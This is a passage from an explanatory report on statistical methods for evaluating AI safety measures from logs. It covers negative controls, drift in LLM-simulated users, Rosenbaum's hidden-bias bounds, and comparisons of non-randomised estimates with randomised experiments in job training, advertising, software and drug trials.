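Counts can also reveal whether a router's logged probabilities are accurate. If the router records a 5% chance of the safer model for each of 8,000 conversations, about 400 should get it. A count of 320 would be about four standard deviations below that. But a check on group sizes misses bias if both groups lose the same number of cases for different reasons, for example if distressed users leave one group and impatient users leave the other.

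### Effects that should not exist

A negative control is an outcome that the measure can't affect, or a treatment that can't affect the outcome. Any apparent effect must then come from bias or chance. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes research in which older people vaccinated against flu were less likely to be hospitalized during the flu season. The difference was virtually the same before the season began. The vaccine couldn't have prevented flu that was not yet spreading, so healthier people had probably been more likely to get vaccinated.

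An evaluator studying businesses that opt in to a filter could use a negative control treatment, such as monthly email reports, which can't affect the model's replies. If businesses that opt in to the reports also have fewer failures, careful businesses may be more likely to opt in to things in general, and some of the filter's apparent benefit may be due to their care.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for using a negative control to detect confounding. The safety measure must not affect the control, and the control must share the confounders that could bias the main result. Data can't verify the second condition, yet in a review the paper cites, only 4.3% of 184 papers explained why the control should share the bias.

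Even a control that meets both conditions can fail to reveal a large bias. In the earlier example of 200 high-risk conversations, 95 of the 160 routed ones and 5 of the other 40 are acute. An analyst who can't see which are acute might still know whether each user wrote to the chatbot late at night in the previous week, which today's choice of model can't affect. If 30% of acute users and 20% of milder ones wrote late at night, the expected shares are 25.9% in the routed group and 21.3% in the other.

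This 4.7-point difference comes from the same hidden confounder that biases the main comparison by almost 19 points. But its standard error is 7.3 points, so an analyst testing at the 5% level would miss the difference about nine times in ten. To detect it 80% of the time, the analyst would need about 3,800 high-risk conversations instead of 200.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn against treating a null result from a negative control as proof that no confounding remains. Two biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the control but not in the main result. A control may also have a confounder of its own and falsely indicate bias in the main result. PRAIM's placebo analysis was too imprecise to rule out a large bias.

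### Simulated users who change with the treatment

Negative controls have shown that when a language model plays the users in an experiment, the warning being tested can change the traits of the simulated user. The evaluator starts two conversations with the same persona, one with the warning and one without, to compare how the same user responds. But a short persona leaves most of the user's traits unspecified, and the model fills them in based on the text that follows, which differs between the two conversations.

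Suppose a persona specifies only that the user is a 30-year-old man. Without a warning about self-harm, the model plays him as distressed in 10% of conversations. With the warning, it plays him as distressed in 30%, because the warning is evidence that he needed one. If distressed users make a dangerous request half the time and others 5% of the time, the share of conversations with a dangerous request rises from 9.5% to 18.5%. The warning appears to almost double dangerous requests, although it has no effect on either kind of user.

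Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this "user drift" and treat it as selection bias. If $L$ stands for the traits in the persona and $X$ for all the user's traits, drift means that

$$P(X \mid A=1, L) \neq P(X \mid A=0, L),$$

even though both conversations start from the same $L$. In a real experiment, the treatment comes too late to change who the participants were at the start.

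Lin and colleagues tested six language models in three settings. In the first, each simulated person had an age and sex from a real opinion poll. The model read a statement arguing for or against making border security a priority, then rated the importance of reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, simulated users discussed a book or a film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

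For the negative controls, the researchers asked about race, citizenship, political party and ideology, along with some questions specific to each setting. They put these questions in separate branches of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another. For most models, they used 100 personas in each setting and ran each persona 30 times under both treatments. They measured drift by the total variation distance,

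$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac12 \sum_z \big|P(Z=z \mid A=1,L) - P(Z=z \mid A=0,L)\big|,$$

which is 0 if the answers have the same distribution under both treatments and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Lin and colleagues found substantial drift across models and settings before any correction. In the opinion survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, drifted much more. In the film setting, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted. They suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from limited information. The film results fit this explanation, but Gemma-3-4B's large drift in the survey doesn't.

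Some measured drift would appear by chance even if the treatment changed nothing. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, 30 runs per treatment give an average chance distance of about 0.10. Gemini 3 Flash had only five runs for each of ten personas, which raises the chance distance to about 0.25, so its drift isn't directly comparable with that of the other models.

The controls also aren't equally convincing. A statement about immigration can't change anyone's race. But one of the two statements mentions national security, and one control question asks how important it is to deal with terrorism. Real people might answer that question differently after reading the statement, so a different answer would not necessarily mean that the simulated person had become someone else.

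### Adding detail to the persona

To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues asked each simulated user for more details after the treatment. They picked one run at random from the two treatments, added its answers to the persona, and restarted both conversations. Each round added two details. The first three rounds covered region, income, education, marital status and religion, and later rounds covered topics closely related to the experiment.

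In the survey, drift eventually fell, but for several models it first rose when the researchers added general details such as income and education. Adding details about religion and then about the topic itself reduced it. The results were mixed in the conversations about books and films. For example, drift clearly fell for Gemma-4-31B in both settings but changed little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects also shifted during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates.

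A stable estimate can still be wrong, because some of the added details could be part of the treatment's real effect. For example, one question is about how immigration affects the local economy, and one of the statements is that immigrants contribute to the economy. If the statement would change a real person's answer, fixing that answer in advance removes part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. Evaluators could avoid this by adding only details that the treatment couldn't change, such as a history of depression in a test of a warning. They would still need real users to check whether the simulated reactions are realistic, because the study's measure of drift only compares simulated users with one another.

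### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Analysts can use the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's hidden-bias bound to calculate how strongly a hidden confounder would have to influence assignment to explain the result. The calculation does not test whether such a confounder exists.

Suppose an evaluator pairs businesses that have the same recorded features, where one business in each pair opted in to a filter and the other did not. In 100 of these pairs, only one business had a serious failure. The comparison relies on these discordant pairs, because pairs with the same outcome favour neither side. In 65 of the 100 discordant pairs, the business without the filter had the failure.

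If the filter does nothing, the same businesses would have failed anyway, and only the decision to opt in determines which way each pair counts. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability of opting in for the business that avoided failure, and $\pi_2$ the probability for the one that failed. Given that exactly one of them opted in, the probability that it was the first is

$$\frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_2)}{\pi_1(1-\pi_2)+\pi_2(1-\pi_1)} = \frac{\omega}{1+\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)}.$$

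If recorded features capture everything relevant, $\omega = 1$ and each pair is a fair coin toss. Now suppose a hidden confounder can make one business's odds of opting in up to $\Gamma$ (gamma) times the other's. The probability that a pair favours the filter is then at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$, so the one-sided p-value is at most

$$\sum_{k=65}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{100-k}.$$

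| Gamma | Highest chance that a pair favours a useless filter | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 0.002 |
| 1.10 | 52.4% | 0.007 |
| 1.20 | 54.5% | 0.022 |
| 1.29 | 56.3% | 0.049 |
| 1.30 | 56.5% | 0.053 |
| 1.50 | 60.0% | 0.18 |

The result looks strong if there is no hidden bias, but a confounder that shifts the odds of opting in by 30% could explain it. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) reports a similar limit, a gamma of 1.34, for a study of whether repeating a school year makes Chilean pupils less likely to repeat another. By contrast, Hasegawa and Small cite Rosenbaum's calculation that the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer would hold up to a gamma of about 6 (*Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*, 2017).

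More data raises the limit only up to a point. With 650 of 1,000 discordant pairs in favour of the filter, the limit rises from 1.29 to about 1.66. With a 65–35 split, it can never exceed 65/35, or about 1.86, because a confounder of that strength would produce the whole split by itself.

### Is such a confounder plausible?

To judge whether a gamma of 1.29 is plausible, an analyst can compare it with the strongest recorded confounder. This requires splitting gamma into the confounder's influence on assignment and its influence on the outcome. Suppose one business in each pair has careful staff and the other doesn't. Careful staff multiply the odds of opting in by $\lambda$, and in a discordant pair the odds are $\delta$ to 1 that the careful business is the one that avoids failure. The business that avoids failure is then the one with the filter if carefulness predicts both correctly or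 neither, which has probability

$$\frac{\lambda\delta+1}{(1+\lambda)(1+\delta)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Gamma = \frac{\lambda\delta+1}{\lambda+\delta}.$$

The last formula appears in Rosenbaum's software manual, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Multiple Outcomes*. If the strongest recorded confounder, such as having a security team, has $\lambda = \delta = 2$, a hidden one of equal strength would give a gamma of 1.25. The filter result would just survive, with a p-value of at most about 0.035. If both were 2.5, gamma would be 1.45 and the result would not survive. An evaluator who has already found one confounder of that strength should hesitate to assume there isn't another.

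This comparison is more useful than a fixed pass mark. *Effect of extracurricular tutoring on adolescent students cognitive ability* treats results as reliable if they hold at a gamma of 2, and its own result holds at 2.7. But in the example with acute and milder conversations, the hidden difference corresponds to a gamma of almost 5. That difference made the safer model look worse, but an equally strong confounder in the other direction could easily make a useless measure look good.

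The bound can also be too pessimistic because it allows for the worst bias in every pair. In a study of 699 Toronto drivers who had crashed, researchers compared phone use just before the crash with phone use at the same time on an earlier day. Some drivers may not have been driving on the earlier day and may use a mobile phone only when they drive, which makes the odds ratio for them practically infinite. Hasegawa and Small show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst can apply the bound to the average bias instead. In the filter example, even if 10 of the 100 pairs were certain to favour the filter and the other 90 had an even chance of doing so, the average chance would be 55% and the p-value at most 0.027. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) describes another method, which limits the bias in most pairs but leaves it unlimited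 in the others.

Matching is rarely exact, so gamma also has to cover any remaining differences in recorded features, as *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) points out. Gamma doesn't cover problems such as dropout or a biased judge. A low limit shows only that a weak confounder could have produced the result, not that the result is wrong. The same cautions apply to Kireyev's limits for the refusal study.

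### Can several weak checks add up to a strong one?

The main objection to all these checks is that passing several of them can give readers more confidence in a study than it deserves. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, a comparison of two prostate cancer drugs, reports 26 significant effects whose average gamma limit was only 1.14. It recommends caution but concludes that the potential bias "must be seen as small", partly because placebo tests and another estimation method gave reassuring results.

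Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious bias and runs three independent checks. They would detect the bias with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If all three pass, the probability of serious bias is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.95^3} \approx 37\%.$$

Passing all three checks lowers the probability of bias by only 13 points, to 37%. If each check had an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the probability would fall to about 1%. The 37% is too low if the checks share a weakness, for example because they all use the same log and the confounder was never recorded in it.

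Evaluators can choose the checks in advance and calculate how large a bias each could detect. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will count as a null result. These steps prevent evaluators from trying ten negative controls and reporting only the three that pass. They also make evaluators deal with weak checks before they have a favourable result to defend.

The plan should start from the smallest bias that would change the decision. Suppose a company will keep a filter only if a bias of two points couldn't account for its benefit. In the example of late-night messages, the bias in the main result was four times the bias in the control, so to rule out a two-point bias, the control's whole confidence interval would have to lie within half a point of zero. That would take more than 50,000 conversations in each group, even if the estimate were exactly zero. A company with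 fewer conversations could look for a control that is more closely related to the confounder, or admit in advance that passing this check will be only weak evidence against bias.

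## How close do non-randomised estimates come to randomised ones?

Researchers use the checks described so far to look for signs of bias when they don't know the true effect. If a randomised experiment has already measured the effect, they can measure the bias directly by estimating the same effect from non-randomised data and comparing it with the experimental result. This method is called a within-study comparison.

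*Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark* (2020) describes two ways to check how close a non-randomised estimate comes to a randomised one. Researchers can keep the experiment's treated group and compare it with untreated people from another source, or they can use a separate dataset in which some people got the same treatment.

### LaLonde's job-training test

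The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986. It used the National Supported Work programme, which trained Americans with very poor job prospects, such as school dropouts and former prisoners. The programme assigned people at random to the training or to a control group, and in LaLonde's sample the training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the adjustment methods economists then used. The new estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if the programme had reduced earnings.

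The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that in 1975, before the training, the trainees earned about $3,000 on average and the men in one of the surveys about $19,000. That difference is 18 times the effect LaLonde was trying to recover.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much better results from part of the same data. They used propensity scores to find survey men who resembled the trainees, and ignored the rest. They also kept only men whose 1974 earnings were on record. A second year of earnings helps because people often sign up for training after a bad year. Two men who earned nothing in 1975 look alike if only that year is on record, even if one of them had a good job in 1974. In this smaller sample the experimental effect was $1,794, and their estimates came close to it.

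With 185 trainees, cutting the survey comparison group from 15,922 men to 185 raises the standard error by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limits precision.

Later researchers doubted that Dehejia and Wahba had solved the problem. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd (2005) tried three versions of the data, described in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), and found that the estimates depended heavily on the sample and on the variables in the propensity score. Imbens and Xu find that modern methods give similar estimates once the groups overlap, but that these estimates generally fail placebo tests. The methods still estimate an "effect" of the training on earnings from before it began, so their agreement with the experiment may be partly luck.

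In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) repeated LaLonde's test with current methods. The experimental result was $1,761. With one survey, all four estimates fell between about $1,100 and $2,400. With the other, three estimates were around $1,000 and the fourth was about −$1,300.

### 663 advertising experiments

Facebook's advertising system is more like a safety router than a job-training programme is, because software decides who gets the treatment. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) studied 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each experiment, Facebook withheld the ad from a random control group. For everyone else, automated auctions determined who saw it, based partly on predictions of who would respond.

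The researchers measured lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the share of exposed users who took an action such as buying a product. Some users in the advertising group never saw the ad, so the experimental estimate needed the same kind of correction as an estimate from a router with exceptions.

For the non-randomised estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users who saw the ad with users who could have seen it but didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including users' recent dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's predictions of how they would respond. One of their two methods was double machine learning, which Frauen and colleagues recommend for routers. The table shows the medians.

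| What users did | Lift in the experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching | Error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle step, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late step, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The last column is the median size of the individual errors, so it doesn't equal the difference between the medians. For example, suppose 1,050 people saw an ad and bought the product. If the lift is 5%, 1,000 of them would have bought it anyway and the ad produced 50 sales. An analyst who estimates a lift of 24% would credit the ad with about 203 sales.

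In about four out of five cases, adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the experimental one than a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users did. But about three-quarters of the adjusted estimates still differed significantly from the experimental ones.

Gordon and colleagues think the main problem is the data rather than the methods. Facebook runs a new auction each time it has a chance to show someone an ad, and it typically doesn't keep all the information that decided the result. The study's 5,000 features describe the user, but not the state of the system at the time of the auction. An AI company would have the same problem if it stored a profile of each user but not the inputs to its classifier.

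The errors tended to be smaller when advertisers sought new customers than when they targeted people who had already dealt with them. They were also smaller when more of the eligible users hadn't seen the ad, probably because this left more people to use as a comparison group.

### A feature that people could switch on

Young and Dillon, both of Microsoft, studied a new Windows feature that the company released in two ways. In December 2022, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 devices. In a similar group of about 445,000 devices, owners could switch it on themselves, and had done so on 4.5% of them. The published data don't show what the feature does.

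Owners who switched it on used their devices for an average of 54 hours over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. Their devices also scored 1.21 higher on a general measure of performance, while the difference in the experiment was 0.43. After Young and Dillon adjusted for device and user characteristics, the confidence intervals from all five of their methods included the experimental result.

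This success depended on careful modelling. The researchers first removed the 32% of devices with the poorest overlap, nearly all of which lacked the feature. They also tuned the machine-learning models that predicted adoption and performance. Some flexible models with default settings gave estimates no better than the unadjusted difference, and one gave −55 with a standard error of 84. Analysts can guard against such errors without an experiment by choosing the models that best predict new data, since these generally also gave the best estimates of the effect.

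No method came close to the experimental result for a different outcome, the one Microsoft had designed the feature to change. The experiment showed a fall of 43%, but the best adjusted estimate was a fall of 54%, about the same as the unadjusted estimate. Young and Dillon suspect they were missing a confounder. Among devices with the feature, the recorded characteristics predicted this outcome barely better than chance.

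The two groups also may not have had quite the same treatment. The experiment covered the first two weeks of use, while some volunteers may have had the feature for months, and people who go looking for a feature may use it more. Part of the 11-point gap could therefore be a real difference in the effect.

A sensitivity analysis, which like gamma measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result, made the less accurate estimate look more trustworthy. The estimated effect on general performance was correct, but a confounder could cancel it by explaining 1.3% of the remaining variation in both adoption and performance. The estimated effect on the targeted outcome was a quarter too large, yet a confounder would have to explain 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and that outcome to cancel it. This effect is so large that no plausible confounder could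 reduce it to zero, but one could still distort its size, which a company needs to know to weigh a filter's benefit against its drawbacks.

The non-randomised data were more useful for ranking. They correctly ordered groups of devices by the size of the effect on the targeted outcome, although they overstated the effect in every group.

### Imitating drug trials with insurance records

Medical researchers have made many more of these comparisons. In the RCT-DUPLICATE programme, partly funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss describe the method in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, the team applied the trial's entry rules to patients who had just started one of two drugs. It matched the patients on more than 100 characteristics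 and registered its plan before comparing their outcomes.

The correlation between the trial results and the claims results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after the fact, so the difference is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. Leaving out one or two unusual trials could also move the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

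A more direct measure is how often the two results differ by no more than chance would explain. If both studies always estimated the same effect without bias, this should be true of about 95% of pairs. It was true of 75% of all pairs, and of 88% of those in which the non-randomised study closely copied the randomised one.

The table gives four examples as hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.86 means that the event under study, such as a heart attack, occurred at a 14% lower rate with the drug.

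| Trial | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted | Closely copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA-REG | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 | Yes |
| ONTARGET | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 | Yes |
| SAVOR-TIMI | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 | No |
| IMPACT | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 | No |

SAVOR-TIMI compared a diabetes drug with a placebo. Insurers don't pay for placebos, so the claims study compared the drug with a much cheaper, older one. Patients who get an expensive new drug may be wealthier, and insurance claims record wealth poorly. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for lung disease, patients had to stop their usual medication when they entered, which may have made some of them worse. Ordinary patients don't do this, so the claims study measured a different effect. The claims study of ONTARGET copied the trial closely and still got the wrong result.

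The programme also predicted the results of trials that were still running. Duke-Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) lists seven predictions. Six of the trials now have results, and four of those agree with the predictions to within chance. The most impressive prediction was for SOUL, a trial of a diabetes drug, where the unadjusted ratio in the claims was 0.54, the adjusted ratio was 0.85, and the trial result was 0.86. The prediction for PRONOUNCE is less impressive because that trial ended early with an interval of 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

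Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of this kind from 49 studies. The correlation between the randomised and non-randomised estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. The non-randomised estimates were neither too high nor too low on average, but a single study can still be well off. In 43 of the 106 pairs, the non-randomised estimate was off by 20% or more.

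### What makes a small gap more likely?

*Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) ranks designs by whether they have a local comparison group, an earlier measurement of the outcome and other rich data. Non-randomised estimates should also come closer to randomised ones when the assignment rule is known and both define the effect in the same way. The table compares the studies on four of these features.

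| | LaLonde's surveys | Facebook ads | Windows feature | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data record what decided the treatment | No | In part | In part | In part |
| Earlier measurement of the outcome | One year, later two | Previous 30 days | No | Medical history |
| Comparison group from the same place and time | Same years, other places | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Same effect in both estimates | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | In about half |
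| Gap | Large, smaller with better-matched men | Large | None for one outcome, a quarter for the other | Usually small if closely copied |

Methods that use **known assignment rules** have the strongest support, though mainly from other studies. Duncan Chaplin and colleagues (2018) pooled 15 comparisons between randomised experiments and regression discontinuity, which relies on a known cutoff, and found an average bias below 0.01 standard deviations. In advertising, Gordon and colleagues describe a study by Tunuguntla (2021) whose estimate matched the experiment. That study had detailed auction records, which their own data lacked.

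**Earlier measurements of the outcome** seem to have helped with the job-training data, but Dehejia and Wahba changed the sample and the method at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra year of earnings. The Facebook estimates had large errors even though the data included earlier outcomes, and Young and Dillon recovered one of their two effects without any earlier measurements.

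**A comparison group from the same place and time** removes some differences, such as those between local job markets, but not differences between people who face the same choice on the same day. The Facebook and Windows studies both had such a group, but only the Windows study produced a non-randomised estimate close to its experimental one, and on only one outcome.

Using **the same definition of the effect** clearly affected how closely the randomised and non-randomised estimates agreed in the drug studies. This is partly because two correct estimates of different effects will usually disagree. An evaluator should therefore check the definitions before blaming a gap on selection bias. For instance, a randomised test of a router on all its traffic measures the average effect across that traffic, while an analysis of its logs may measure the average effect on only the treated traffic.

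### Limits of the comparisons

Published comparisons may overstate how close typical non-randomised studies come to randomised ones. RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that seemed possible to copy. In the review by Wang and colleagues, only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, and in all of them the analysts could have known the trial's result before they began. They could have kept adjusting their analysis until its result matched the trial's, or left a mismatch unpublished. The review also cites an analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the non-randomised study was published before the trial. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, although they were not designed to copy a trial.

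A small gap can also be luck. If a non-randomised estimate had a bias as large as the standard error of the difference between the two results, the pair would still pass the chance test 83% of the time. The experiment can also be wrong. The hazard ratio was 1.12 in EINSTEIN-PE, a trial of a blood thinner, but 0.67 in the claims study. A sister trial of the same drug in patients with a related condition gave 0.68, so chance may have pushed the EINSTEIN-PE result too high.

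*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) points out that most of the older comparisons concern job training and education. Within-study comparisons of AI safety measures are rare, if any exist. The comparison of PRAIM with MASAI doesn't qualify, because the two studies tested different software. For refusals, Kireyev notes that a randomised test would measure the average effect on consenting users, while the log analysis measures the effect on risky prompts that the model refused. Even a company that ran both would have to reconcile these two definitions of the effect before comparing the results.

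An AI company could make a cleaner comparison by copying an experiment that William Shadish and colleagues published in 2008. They randomly split students into two groups. Students in one group were randomly assigned to vocabulary or mathematics training, and students in the other chose between them. After adjustment, the two versions gave similar results. A chatbot company could let moderators choose which conversations go to a safer model in a random half of cases, and assign the other half by coin toss. The difference between the two estimates would show how much bias remained after adjusting for the moderators' choices. The company could limit the test to milder conversations for safety, but the bias might differ in serious ones.

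Once researchers have measured a gap, they can try to use it to correct other studies. The Duke-Margolis Institute webinar presents a method for doing this when a company wants to use an approved drug for a new condition. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta_2 = \hat\theta_2^{\text{log}} - \big(\hat\theta_1^{\text{log}} - \hat\theta_1^{\text{random}}\big).$$

Suppose a filter reduces failures by 4 points in a randomised test of one product, but by 6 points in an adjusted analysis of its logs. If an analysis of a second product's logs gives a reduction of 5 points, subtracting the 2-point gap gives a corrected figure of 3. The correction adds noise, so if the three estimates each have a standard error of 1 point, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.7. The correction also assumes that the bias is the same in both products, and testing that requires a second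 experiment. The Windows study is a reason to doubt such assumptions, because its two outcomes came from the same devices in the same two weeks, yet the gap was close to zero for one and 11 points for the other.
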